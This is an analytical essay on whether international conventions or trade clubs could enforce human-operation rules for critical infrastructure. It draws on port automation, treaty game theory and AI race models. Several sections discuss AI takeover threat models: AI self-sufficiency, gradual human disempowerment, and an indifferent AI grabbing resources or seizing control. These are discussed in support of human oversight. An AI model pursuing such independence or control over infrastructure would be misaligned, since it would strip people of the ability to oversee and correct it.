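# International conventions and trade clubs as vehicles for shared limits on automating critical infrastructure

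## What a shared limit on automation would be and why some want one

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure quickly harms a whole society, such as power, water, ports, shipping, aviation and nuclear plants. People have always run these systems, with growing help from machines, and in some places software now does most of the work. Some researchers, trade unionists and commentators want the law to keep people involved in running them. Because firms and states compete across borders, this raises the question of whether governments could agree on such a rule, and whether a treaty or a trade arrangement could hold them to it.

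The port operator DP World, for example, has four container terminals in Australia and plans to bring in automated trucks. The Maritime Union of Australia says this could eliminate up to a thousand jobs, about 60 per cent of the dockers, according to The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* (2026). A rival, Victoria International Container Terminal, has operated in the Port of Melbourne since 2017. MarineLink's *Victoria International Container Terminal Deploys Hybrid Automatic Container Carriers* (2026) describes it as the only fully automated container terminal in the southern hemisphere. The terminal is expanding to handle more than 1.6 million twenty-foot containers a year.

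*Automated Container Terminals, 2025*, from Port Economics, Management and Policy, calls a terminal semi-automated if it has automatic stacking cranes, fully automated if it also has driverless yard vehicles, and completely automated if it also has remote-controlled or automatic cranes at the ship's side. A "fully automated" terminal can therefore still have conventional ship-side cranes. Port Economics, Management and Policy counted 71 fully or partially automated terminals as of mid-2024, 8.3 per cent of the world's main container terminals.

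Even the most advanced automated ports have staff. Asia Business Daily's *'100% Automation Rate' Smart Port, China Tianjin Chichai Port* describes a terminal in Tianjin, in northern China, where about 30 people work in 12-hour shifts in a control centre 700 metres from the dock. *O porto chinês que funciona com guindastes automatizados e caminhões sem motorista* (2026), from the regional Brazilian news site UAI Notícias, reports that a crane operator at Yangshan, near Shanghai, may sit in an office 100 kilometres from the quay, and that software covers 90 per cent of the crane's path before the operator makes the last fine adjustment. A law that keeps people in charge therefore has to settle whether it is enough for them to work away from the quay.

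### Possible rules, from weak to strong

A human-operation rule legally requires people, not only machines, to carry out or command specified functions. Human oversight is weaker because it requires only that a person be able to step in. Here is how the main options would apply to a terminal that a crew runs from a distant control room.

| Rule | What the operator must do | Would the remote-run terminal comply? |
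|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Give a person the means to monitor, interrupt or override the system | Yes, with one person at a screen |
| Human in command | Have a qualified person take the decisions that the law lists | Yes, if the crew decides and does not merely click "approve" |
| Staffing floor | Keep a minimum number of qualified people on duty | Depends on the number |
| Tested manual fallback | Prove in drills that staff can run the site without the automation | Doubtful, if the crew has never practised |
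| Ban on unattended operation | Stop work whenever no qualified person is on site | No, if "on site" means the quay |

The order is approximate. A high minimum staffing requirement could easily cost more than a modest programme of drills, and a ban on unattended operation would achieve very little if a single watchman were enough to satisfy it.

Manual fallback is the least familiar of these rules. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *proving human fallback before ai runs the system*, reduces it to one test: "could this institution run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week?" In its example, the management of a petrochemical plant decides in advance when the AI must be demoted to an adviser or switched off: when sensor data is corrupt, when the unit approaches a safety limit, or when an operator senses that the recommendations do not fit what the unit is doing. The console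 operator can make the change without waiting for a distant AI team. The crew then has a target time, perhaps 30 minutes, for stabilising the unit by hand. When the AI is restored, it only advises at first, while people keep running the unit and check its advice. In the essay's fictional drill, the crew expects to regain control within half an hour but needs far longer, and a junior operator realises they have seen the column run without the AI optimiser only in training slides. A regulator could already order a real drill of this kind.

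The legal power to switch a system off is of little use without that kind of practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps its authority over a system and physical access to it, but still finds it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

### Three reasons to keep people in the work

The most ambitious argument is about AI systems themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they cannot function without human labour. People exert control visibly through votes and boycotts, but also because a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and the paper treats them as a preview of what happens when that dependence weakens. If machines replace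 people throughout society, both kinds of control could fade without any AI ever seizing power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while human influence erodes. Kulveit and colleagues are also writing about whole societies, so a rule for ports and reactors would preserve only a small part of the dependence they describe.

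Other writers make the point in more physical terms. AI needs electricity and people run the power plants, so the research group AI Impacts reasons that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, treats self-sufficiency as a milestone, which an AI population reaches if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human died. That would take robots that repair the grid, mine quartz and make chips. If people still built and maintained the power plants, even very able AI systems might not be self-sufficient. CleanTechnica's *A Better Way To Look At AI Safety* (2025) proposes an outright ban on AI control of power generation, gas lines and water treatment for a different reason, which is that a rogue program cannot cause a disaster through controls it has no access to. Inspectors already visit most such plants,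 so the article argues that violations would be fairly easy to detect.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives a formal answer to how much dependence would be enough. In its model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, with share $x$ going to the humans. The AI reaches its full output only if humans get at least $\bar{x}$, the share that sustains their labour and infrastructure. Below that, it keeps a fraction $\theta$ of its productivity. $\theta$ therefore measures the AI's independence from humans, from 0 (it produces nothing without them) to 1 (it does not need them). The share $x_h$ leaves humans exactly as well off as they were before AI.

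Now take an AI that cares nothing for people. If it grabs everything, it produces $\kappa\theta$, where $\kappa$ is its capability. If it leaves humans a sufficient share $x$, it produces $\kappa(1-x)$. It does better with the deal only when $1-x > \theta$, and humans do better only when $x > x_h$. A deal that satisfies both exists exactly when

$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x}, x_h).$$

Suppose people need 30 per cent of resources to match their old standard of living and 20 per cent to keep working. Then a deal exists as long as $\theta$, the share of its full productivity that the AI could manage alone, is below 70 per cent. This condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, so greater capability alone doesn't make an AI less dependent on people. A rule requiring human operation is in effect an attempt to use the law to keep $\theta$ low.

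This protection is still limited. The inequality shows that a good deal exists but does not guarantee that humans will get it. On Mohseni's illustrative path, the AI's growing bargaining power pushes humans below their old standard before its independence reaches the threshold. Mohseni also assumes that independence rises with capability, and concludes that mutual need is no substitute for alignment, meaning an AI that cares how people fare.

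Estimates of how long AI will depend on human workers vary widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives a median of 50 years. They also disagree about how many workers would be needed. Cotra suggests that a mostly robotic economy might need only thousands of people for the leftover tasks, while Lee guesses tens of millions, because somebody has to be at the mine in Chile when the robot gets stuck. Both can picture people who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them. This complicates the safety case for a minimum staffing rule, because such workers would count toward the minimum and could still stop work, but would not know how to run the system themselves. Cotra also grants that an AI might take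 control while it still depended on human labor. If the safety argument supports any rule, it supports one that keeps people skilled enough to run the system and in charge of it.

Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech draws a different conclusion from the same premise. In The University Network's *Georgia Tech Scholar*, he says he thinks fears of an all-powerful AI are misplaced because an AI would need robots, factories and energy to act at scale. His argument is reassuring only as long as people still supply those things.

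The argument from resilience is more modest and does not assume a rogue AI. Software fails, attackers break in, and people who only monitor a reliable machine lose the ability to do its work themselves. *proving human fallback before ai runs the system* cites aviation, where crews who are nominally in charge struggle to fly by hand when the automation cuts out, and raises a similar concern about power and water operators who lose their forecasting tools in a heat wave. RAND, the American research organisation, warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under the control of a hostile AI. There is decent evidence of skill loss in cockpits and some clinical work, but according to the essay on human fallback, nobody has measured it sector-wide for chemical plants that use AI.

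Another argument for a limit is protecting jobs, and this is the one people organise around on the docks. The Maritime Union complains that DP World is replacing skilled workers "without public consent, without proper rules, and without government oversight". CICTAR, a tax justice group that prepared a report with the union, calculates that dockers' share of DP World's Australian revenue has fallen from about half to about a third. It expects further automation to widen the operator's margin without changing its charges. The union wants a 28-hour week without loss of pay for members whose jobs are at risk, which would share the gains from automation but still allow a terminal to automate.

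People who want limits on automation want different ones. Drills would satisfy someone who worries about cyberattacks but do little to protect a truck driver's job. A high minimum staffing requirement would please the driver but might still leave an AI in command of everyone on the shift.

### What a limit would cost

The obvious drawback of a shared limit is lost productivity. On 1 January 2025 the automated terminal at Qingdao averaged 60.9 units per crane per hour during one loading task. China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, reported this as a world record for terminals of its kind, but it is not a yearly average. Xinde Marine News reports that the company behind another automated terminal claims 80 per cent fewer on-site staff than a traditional terminal and 30 per cent higher efficiency. If the company's figures are roughly right, a staffing floor would forfeit much of the labour saving,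 but it would reduce throughput only if the extra people slowed the machines. An oversight rule would reduce productivity very little.

People also make mistakes, and docks are dangerous. Crane operators at older terminals climb to a cab 45 metres up and lean over the load for hours, and in heavy swell they lose their visual reference point on the moving deck, according to UAI Notícias. In January 2026 Qingdao used vacuum pads to moor a 366-metre container ship. PierNext's *Automated vacuum mooring for mega container ships* reports that such a mooring takes under 30 seconds, with no lines and no human intervention. A strict ban on unattended operation could send workers back to places where they are less safe.

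A government also cannot create qualified staff by decree. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, noted that a shortage of trained people keeps hampering plans to bring chip-making back to the United States. Kulveit and colleagues describe how such shortages reinforce themselves. Once a task looks likely to be automated, firms stop training people for it and young people stop learning it, which makes automation more necessary. A credible staffing rule might break that cycle by giving firms and young people confidence that the jobs will exist, though a new reactor operator takes years to train.

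RAND sees no straightforward regulation that would prevent risky combinations of robots and AI without hindering innovation, and thinks robots will do more good than harm in most settings. Kulveit and colleagues favour mandatory oversight of critical decisions, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because firms will work harder to get around a limit the more value it destroys.

### Why one country might not manage alone

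National law could solve much of the problem in the Australian case. It could bind DP World and its automated rival in Melbourne equally, and an importer in Victoria has little choice but to use an Australian port. A city's water supply cannot be moved abroad. There is therefore some reason to doubt governments that blame foreign competition for their inaction on such systems.

Elsewhere, a state that limits automation alone can lose business. A hub port where containers only change ships can lose that traffic to a neighbouring country, and a shipowner can register a vessel under another flag. Factories may move if staffing rules raise the price of power. A state that sets no limit while others pay for safety is a free rider, and it may also win their traffic. Fear of a rival's lead is even harder to address. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on people for defence, economic development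 or regulation to fall behind those that hand more to AI, and foresee a world where the most disempowered populations have the strongest economies. This fear is strongest in racing states, chiefly the United States and China, which treat leadership in AI as a contest they must not lose.

Unlike the other two arguments, the safety argument also requires many countries to take part. An Australian law protects dockers' jobs in Melbourne however far Shanghai automates its port. But an AI that could rely on fully automated power and factories in one large country would have little need of grid engineers in another. Lee's mine in Chile suggests that a few states might preserve some leverage for everyone by keeping people at an indispensable point in the supply chain, though nobody has shown that such a point exists or would last.

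### Convention, peer review or trade club

A binding convention would make the rule law between states. Negotiators first adopt a text, and governments sign it. Where the treaty calls for ratification, the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that a signature does not yet bind the state but does oblige it to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification makes the treaty binding on the state. A state can also join a treaty that others have already negotiated and signed through accession, which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists as having the same legal effect. The treaty usually enters into force some time after a fixed number of states have joined, according to the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022). Drafters could include a minimum participation clause so that no port state would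 have to pay for extra crews until enough of its competitors, or a large enough share of world container traffic, had joined too. A state leaves by denunciation or withdrawal, which the World Coalition Against the Death Penalty's *Glossary of the Second Optional Protocol* defines as an act expressing the state's will to end its obligations, and many treaties require notice first.

A peer-review treaty is signed and ratified in the same way, but its central duty is to report. Each government would tell the others how many people run its reactors or its grid and how the last manual drill went, and would then answer their questions. A bad report would carry no penalty, which makes it easier for a wary state to join and means that enforcement depends mostly on embarrassment. The Convention on Nuclear Safety is the closest model.

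Members of a trade club share a costly rule and put outsiders at a financial disadvantage, for instance with a border adjustment, a charge on imports that matches what the rule costs domestic producers. The club could rest on a treaty or on national laws that its members pass in parallel. If the charge is well chosen, a member that drops the rule loses more in trade than it saves in wages, so the agreement is self-enforcing and needs no court. A club for human-operated infrastructure would need a process standard, a rule about how a good was made or moved rather than what it is. Such a standard would be hard to apply in practice because a container looks the same whether a docker or an algorithm loaded it.

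### Reasoning from neighbouring cases

No known treaty aims to limit the automation of infrastructure, so there are no direct examples of success or failure to study. Game theory can identify which promises states would have reason to keep, given certain costs and benefits, but for staffing rules those costs and benefits are guesses. Laboratory games test whether people behave as the theory predicts, though the players have only small sums at stake and no voters to face. Trade simulations can estimate how large a tariff would have to be to get outsiders to join, but the estimates depend on how accurately the simulations model world trade.

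Treaty texts show what governments were willing to sign, which in existing AI agreements is mostly some form of human oversight. Decades of compliance records for labour conventions, ship-crewing rules and nuclear safety show whether governments kept such promises. The comparison with limits on automation is weaker in one important respect, because for most of that time no machine could do the whole job at lower cost. Past trade measures show how states react when their exports are at risk, mainly in cases where officials could test a product or estimate its emissions. Customs officials would find it harder to establish who was on shift in a foreign control room.

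The closest match is the negotiations over autonomous ships and single-pilot aircraft, which are directly about removing people. They are also the newest evidence, and so far they show what the parties want more clearly than what they do. Union campaigns show who would push for a treaty and how hard, but a contract with a port operator doesn't bind any government. The record of the United States and China on common rules is the best available guide to whether a limit would cover the states that matter most, though a change of leadership in either country could quickly make that record outdated.

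## How treaties enforce themselves, applied to automation

No court can force a government to keep a promise to staff its ports. *The economics of international agreements* (1995), a report by the economist Scott Barrett for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, explains that an injured state can complain to the International Court of Justice, but the court cannot make the offender appear or accept a punishment. The offender can usually also leave the treaty by giving notice. A limit on automation would therefore last only if each member did better by staying in.

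Barrett developed his theory of self-enforcing treaties to analyse agreements on pollution and fisheries. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he concludes that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he uses the same theory to explain why a few treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, succeed while most barely change what states do. The theory applies to automation if human operators in one country make other countries safer, much as a filter on one country's chimney cleans its neighbours' air.

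A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). Economists first wrote these conditions down in 1983 for price-fixing cartels, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026). A cartel has the same weakness as a treaty, since every firm wants the high price but would rather let the others limit their sales.

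### Ten states and a staffing rule

In a group of ten identical states, each state that keeps human operators loses 5 units of welfare but lowers a shared risk, which is worth 2 units to each of the ten. If $m$ states keep their operators, each of them gets $2m-5$ and each state that automates gets $2m$.

A state that keeps its operators when no other state does gives up 5 and gets back 2, so it automates. All ten reason the same way and all get 0. If all ten kept their operators, each would get $20-5=15$. Every state would prefer that outcome, but if one automated while the others kept their operators, it would get 18, because it would still benefit from the safety the other nine provided.

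Some of the states now sign a treaty and do whatever is best for the members together. With two members, each would get benefits worth 4 at a cost of 5, so neither would act. With three, each gets $6-5=1$. If one of them leaves, the remaining two stop acting and the leaver gets 0, so nobody leaves. A fourth state gets 6 by staying outside and only $8-5=3$ by joining, so nobody joins. A working treaty is therefore stable only with three members.

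The 5 and the 2 come from a laboratory game in Barrett and Dannenberg's *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019), not from measurements at ports. Barrett and Dannenberg note that the stable treaty in this game has three members, however many countries there are. With 190 states, full cooperation would be worth 375 to each. Under the stable treaty, the three members would get 1 each and the 187 free riders would get 6 each.

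Members of a larger treaty can't credibly threaten to automate if anyone leaves, because carrying out the threat would leave them worse off. If one state leaves a treaty of ten, the other nine still get 13 each by keeping the limits and would get 0 by abandoning them. The threat is credible in a treaty of three, because the two remaining states would lose 1 each by keeping the limits after the third left.

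Repeated dealings don't necessarily make states comply with a treaty. In standard game theory, patient players who expect to meet again can sustain almost any bargain by threatening to punish cheats for long enough. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), objects that governments can renegotiate. After a defection, the remaining members have a strong incentive to drop the punishment and sign a new agreement, and a state considering leaving knows this. Two states can still hold each other to an agreement, but full cooperation may be impossible among three or more.

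In the example, each state must keep either all its operators or none. In Barrett's FAO report, ten countries instead choose how much effort to make, at a cost that rises with effort, and the stable treaty again has three members. Each member does more when another country joins, which rewards joining, and less when one leaves. The treaty raises total welfare from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would raise it to 200,000, so the treaty achieves about an eighth of the possible gain.

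### Why more to gain can mean fewer members

In the staffing example, a treaty starts to work once its members' benefits to one another cover the cost, and it stops growing at that point. If each state's operators are worth $b$ to every state and cost $c$, the stable treaty has the smallest number of members $s$ for which $bs$ exceeds $c$, so a larger benefit produces a smaller treaty. Here is the same ten-state example with the cost fixed at 5 and three values of $b$.

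| Benefit to each state | Possible gain, all ten together | Members of the stable treaty | Gain the treaty achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 150 | 3 | 45 |
| 4 | 350 | 2 | 70 |

When operators provide little benefit to other countries, nine states sign and achieve nearly all of the possible gain, which is trivial. Only two sign if that benefit is large, and the rest benefit without joining. The two-state treaty produces a larger gain than the nine-state treaty, but it leaves far more of the possible gain unachieved.

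Many signatures don't necessarily make a treaty effective, because a treaty can attract every country by asking for very little. Barrett points out that free riding then takes the form of full membership with weak duties. For example, governments might all sign a human oversight rule that one person at a screen would satisfy. Their compliance would be weak evidence that they would also obey a rule setting a high minimum staffing level.

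Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, says that an effective climate treaty must attract broad participation and make its members comply, while requiring a substantial change in behaviour. Negotiators who improve one of these often weaken another. If they add penalties, governments ask for easier duties so that they will never be penalised.

The penalty also has to be something other countries impose on the violator. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the following period. But it could demand a generous limit for that period before agreeing to take part, which made the penalty meaningless. A staffing treaty that required violators to hire extra crews the next year would have the same flaw.

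Barrett contrasts this with the tariffs that the United States put on steel in 2002. After the World Trade Organization ruled against them, and less than a year before a US presidential election, the European Union prepared tariffs of its own on goods such as Florida citrus fruit. President Bush withdrew the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Linking a staffing rule to trade is attractive because trade takes place between pairs of countries, so an injured state can punish the offender and nobody else, whereas it can't withhold safety from the offender alone.

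### What a trade barrier changes

Suppose that members of the treaty put up a trade barrier against outsiders, and that the barrier costs both sides 1 for each pair of a member and an outsider. Suppose also that members keep their operators however few they are. A state that joins $k$ other members then faces $9-k$ outsiders and gets

$$2(k+1)-5-(9-k)=3k-12.$$

A country that stays out benefits from the safety that the $k$ members provide but faces a barrier with each of them, so its payoff is $2k-k=k$. Joining is better when $3k-12>k$, that is, when $k>6$.

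| Other members | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 9 | 15 | 9 |

The barrier creates a tipping point. Members leave a club of four because each would do better outside, but a club of eight grows until all ten have joined. With no outsiders left, no one loses anything from the barrier. Having no club and having a complete one are both stable, but everyone is 15 better off with the complete club.

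The trade barrier alone does not get enough states to join. Suppose a government thinks each of the other nine states has an even chance of joining, so it expects 4.5 other members. Its expected payoff is then 1.5 if it joins and 4.5 if it stays out. A cautious government would wait, and if all ten are cautious, the club never starts.

A minimum participation clause deals with this. The treaty, including its barrier, would take effect only when seven states had ratified it. The first state to ratify risks nothing, because it has no obligations until six more have ratified. The seventh gets a payoff of 6 by ratifying and 0 by refusing. After that, each remaining outsider gains by joining. The threshold has to be at or above the tipping point, since a treaty that took effect with four members would expose them to the losses that make small clubs fail.

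If the treaty needed all ten ratifications, each state would compare 15 with 0 and ratify, even without a barrier. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation*, let countries choose the threshold and find that they choose one that binds, which helps explain why most environmental treaties have a minimum participation clause. But in their model the result is a partial coalition, and a unanimity requirement would be hard to maintain. If one state refused, the other nine would still get 13 each by going ahead without it. They would be tempted to lower the threshold, which would leave the holdout with 18. A barrier penalises the holdout even when the others go ahead.

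A harsher barrier helps less than one might expect. If it costs each side $t$ per pair instead of 1, joining is better when

$$k>4.5+\frac{1.5}{t}.$$

If the barrier $t$ is below one third, staying out is better even when all nine other states have joined, so the barrier achieves nothing. Tripling it from 1 to 3 lowers the tipping point from 6 to 5. No barrier can lower it below 4.5, because when outsiders outnumber members, each member faces more barriers than each outsider does. Raising $t$ also leaves the first members worse off, since they face the most barriers.

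The tipping point would fall to 3 if the trade restrictions hurt only outsiders. The economist William Nordhaus assumed something close to this in his study of climate clubs, where outsiders agree in advance not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg think such a promise isn't credible. In their model, outsiders retaliate, and a trade link either creates a tipping point or does no good.

Members must also be willing to impose the trade barrier, and they would have more reason to do so for ports than for water plants. Barrett argues that trade sanctions are most credible when production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty, which economists call leakage, because the sanctions then bring business back to the countries that impose them. Hub ports are exposed to leakage, so club members would have a selfish reason to turn away cargo that had passed through an automated port nearby.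 Waterworks are not exposed to it, so a ban on trade with countries that automate theirs would only hurt the countries that imposed it. Leakage makes limiting port automation costly for a state acting alone, but it could also make a trade club for ports work.

### One state that wants automation much more

Identical states are convenient for arithmetic and do not exist. Let one of the ten be a racing state for which automation is worth 25 rather than 5, and let the other nine form the club. If the racing state joins, it gets $20-25=-5$. If it stays out and the barrier costs it 1 per member, it gets $18-9=9$. It will join only when

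$$18-9t\leq -5,$$

so the barrier has to cost it at least 2.56 per member, two and a half times as much as before.

The nine don't need it to stay together. With $t=1$, each of them gets $18-5-1=12$, and a member that left would get $16-8=8$. A second racing state outside the club would reduce these figures to 9 and 7, so the remaining eight would still stay together. With three outside, the seven members would get 6 whether they stayed or left, and the club would be on the edge of collapse. Racing states can also trade with each other. When there are two, the barrier has to reach about 3.3 to bring either one in alone.

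In this example, it isn't clear that the nine should try to force the racing state to join. Its operators would reduce risk by 20 across all ten countries, but it would lose 25 by keeping them, so forcing it to join would make the world as a whole worse off. The racing state would also end up at −5, compared with 0 before anyone proposed a treaty. Barrett warns that trade penalties may simply start a trade war if the target considers the agreement unfair, and a state in this position would have good reason to consider it unfair.

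The figure of 25 may not be fixed, however, because part of it could reflect fear of what a rival will do with a lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they could not tolerate falling behind. If the United States and China each want automation mainly because the other is automating, each would lose much less than 25 under a limit that bound both. The two might then have to reach a deal before the larger club forms.

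The size of the racing state also matters. In the model, a barrier against it costs each member as little as a barrier against any other state. In practice, a barrier against the United States or China would cost most countries far more than one against a state of average size, so they would be slower to impose it.

Economists have tried dropping the assumption that states are equal, with discouraging results. Effrosyni Diamantoudi analyses a model with two types of country that differ in how much pollution hurts them, and finds that the difference does not enlarge the stable treaty. If the difference is large enough, any stable treaty contains countries of only one type. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, add a threatened embargo to a model of unequal countries. For some parameter values, the embargo holds together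 an agreement that would otherwise fail, but for others it is unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. The tipping point of 6 therefore comes from one simple example, and a negotiator could not copy it into a treaty.

### When the risk has a different shape

We have assumed so far that each state's operators reduce the common risk by the same amount, whatever other states do, but this isn't true of some dangers of automation.

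The clearest exception is self-sufficient AI, because one fully automated country might be enough to sustain it. Suppose that ten equal states each gain 20 if all of them keep their operators, and that nobody gains anything if even one does not. Each state gets 15 under a complete treaty, and a state that left would get 0 because its departure would destroy the benefit for itself too. The treaty needs no barrier, but each state must be confident that the others will keep their operators.

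If one of the ten is a racing state, its decision determines the outcome. It would get $20-25=-5$ by joining, so it refuses, and the other nine then have no reason to pay for operators. A trade barrier or a payment could still bring it in. The nine would gain 15 each from its agreement, 135 altogether, and it needs only 5 to be no worse off, which they could cover with about 0.56 each. The racing state would know how much its consent was worth and could ask for nearly all of the 135. No such bargain was possible in the original example because, without a barrier, the racing state's membership was worth 18 to the others and would have cost it 23.

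At the other extreme, the risk may fall mainly on the country that automates. If a city's water plant fails because nobody can run it by hand, that city goes without water. When a state's operators are worth more than 5 to the state itself, it will keep them whatever its neighbours do, and it needs a good national law rather than a treaty. *To regulate or not* (2019) models an AI race on this assumption. Developers who ignore safety move faster, but only they risk a setback that wipes out their gains. The paper's results therefore can't show whether states need a treaty against a shared danger.

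Interoperability gives states a different kind of problem, a coordination game. If automated ships and ports have to exchange data and mooring signals, each port will want the system that most other ports have. A mismatch that lowers each side's payoff by 1 has the same effect in the arithmetic as the trade barrier, except that nobody has to impose it. Barrett considers the international system very good at coordination but very bad at enforcement. Barrett and Dannenberg cite MARPOL, the agreement on oil pollution from ships. It spread a new technical standard for tankers because coastal states had an incentive to bar non-complying tankers from their ports, and tankers are useless if they can't enter ports.

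A standard for autonomous ships that requires human command might spread in the same way. But if most large ports first adopted a system with no role for people, the same need for compatibility would put a country that wanted to keep its crews at a disadvantage. Early decisions about technical standards could therefore matter more for ports and ships than any penalty that negotiators add later.

For some of these systems, a regional treaty can work better than a global one. The danger from a badly run reactor or a shared power grid falls mostly on nearby countries, and Barrett finds regional problems easier to solve because they involve few states, which deal with one another often. Three neighbours with the original costs and benefits would form a stable treaty that included all of them. Each would gain only 1, but no country would be left outside to free-ride.

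### Secrecy and the pressure to race

The payoff of 25 represents a racing state's strong desire to automate, but not how far competition will push it. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that pressure among teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Most infrastructure has no comparable finish line; the second port to automate, for example, still gets business. The model applies more directly to a state that wants automated power plants and factories because it believes they will help it win the AI race.

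Each of $n$ teams has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e=0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When $\mu$ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by reducing safety.

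Take first the case in which nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth $se$. But the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

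$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

up to a maximum of 1. More enmity and more teams both reduce safety.

If each team knows only its own skill $x$, it chooses a safety level of $s=x/(en-e+1)$, again capped at 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the strongest team wins with a safety level of $s=\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the runner-up, so closer races are more dangerous. For some sample values, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster.

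| Teams | Enmity $e$ | Importance of skill $\mu$ | Nobody knows any skill level | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge here, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to gamble. Whether mutual knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on the other values. In the last row, where enmity is moderate and skill counts for little, letting every team see everything is safer than letting each see only itself. People do seem to gamble when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

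This seems to be a problem for a treaty, which needs inspectors. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, but their model includes no treaty, so it leaves out this harm. Newer work gives the harm more weight. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) and related models let rivals respond to each other over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in one such model, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms can race forever when the risk of a common disaster is low but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's rivals see its internal progress only after a delay.

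A staffing treaty could avoid part of the conflict. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, information about skill, meaning how close each team is to winning, makes the race more dangerous. An inspector checking a staffing floor instead needs to know how many qualified people are on duty and whether they can run the plant by hand. A government could open its control rooms and training records without revealing how good its best AI systems are, although an inspector who watched a manual drill would learn something about what the automation normally does.

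The ten-state example shows roughly how quickly inspectors would have to detect cheating. In a complete club with a barrier of 1, a member that secretly automates gets 18 a year instead of 15 until the others notice. Once they treat it as an outsider, it gets 9. It gains 3 a year while hidden and loses 6 a year afterwards, so the punishment has to last more than half as long as the deception did. If cheating stayed hidden for ten years, the members would have to keep up the barrier for more than five years, even though it also hurts them.

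A government could also obey the rule while preparing to drop it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges the stability of agreements to limit AI development by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. An agreement that is easy to abandon can do well on this test if the first to leave gains only a small advantage. A staffing treaty would do well if all members could automate at about the same speed once it broke down. If one state kept its crews at work while secretly finishing the software to replace them, inspectors would find every post filled until it gave notice, and it would then be in a much better position than the others.

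## Laboratory games and trade simulations of treaty clubs

The trade club in the ten-state example forms only if governments see the tipping point and trust one another to cross it. Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether 600 undergraduates at two German universities could do the same. The students played for cash in groups of five that stayed together for 25 rounds. A student who collected 500 tokens earned €20.

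In every round, each player handed in a red card or a black one. A red card contributed to a benefit shared by the whole group, as a country does when it keeps its operators. The instructions told the students only about cards and payoffs, not trade or public goods. In the ordinary game, a black card always earned 3 tokens more than a red one. The linked game added a trade war, in which two players with different colours lost the gains from trading with each other. These were the payoffs when each trading link was worth 1 token.

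| Other players who hand in red | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game, red card | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary game, black card | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Linked game, red card | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Linked game, black card | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

In the linked game, a player earns more by choosing red only if all four other players choose it too. Half the groups played a version in which a trading link was worth 3 tokens, and in that version a player earned more by choosing red if at least three others did.

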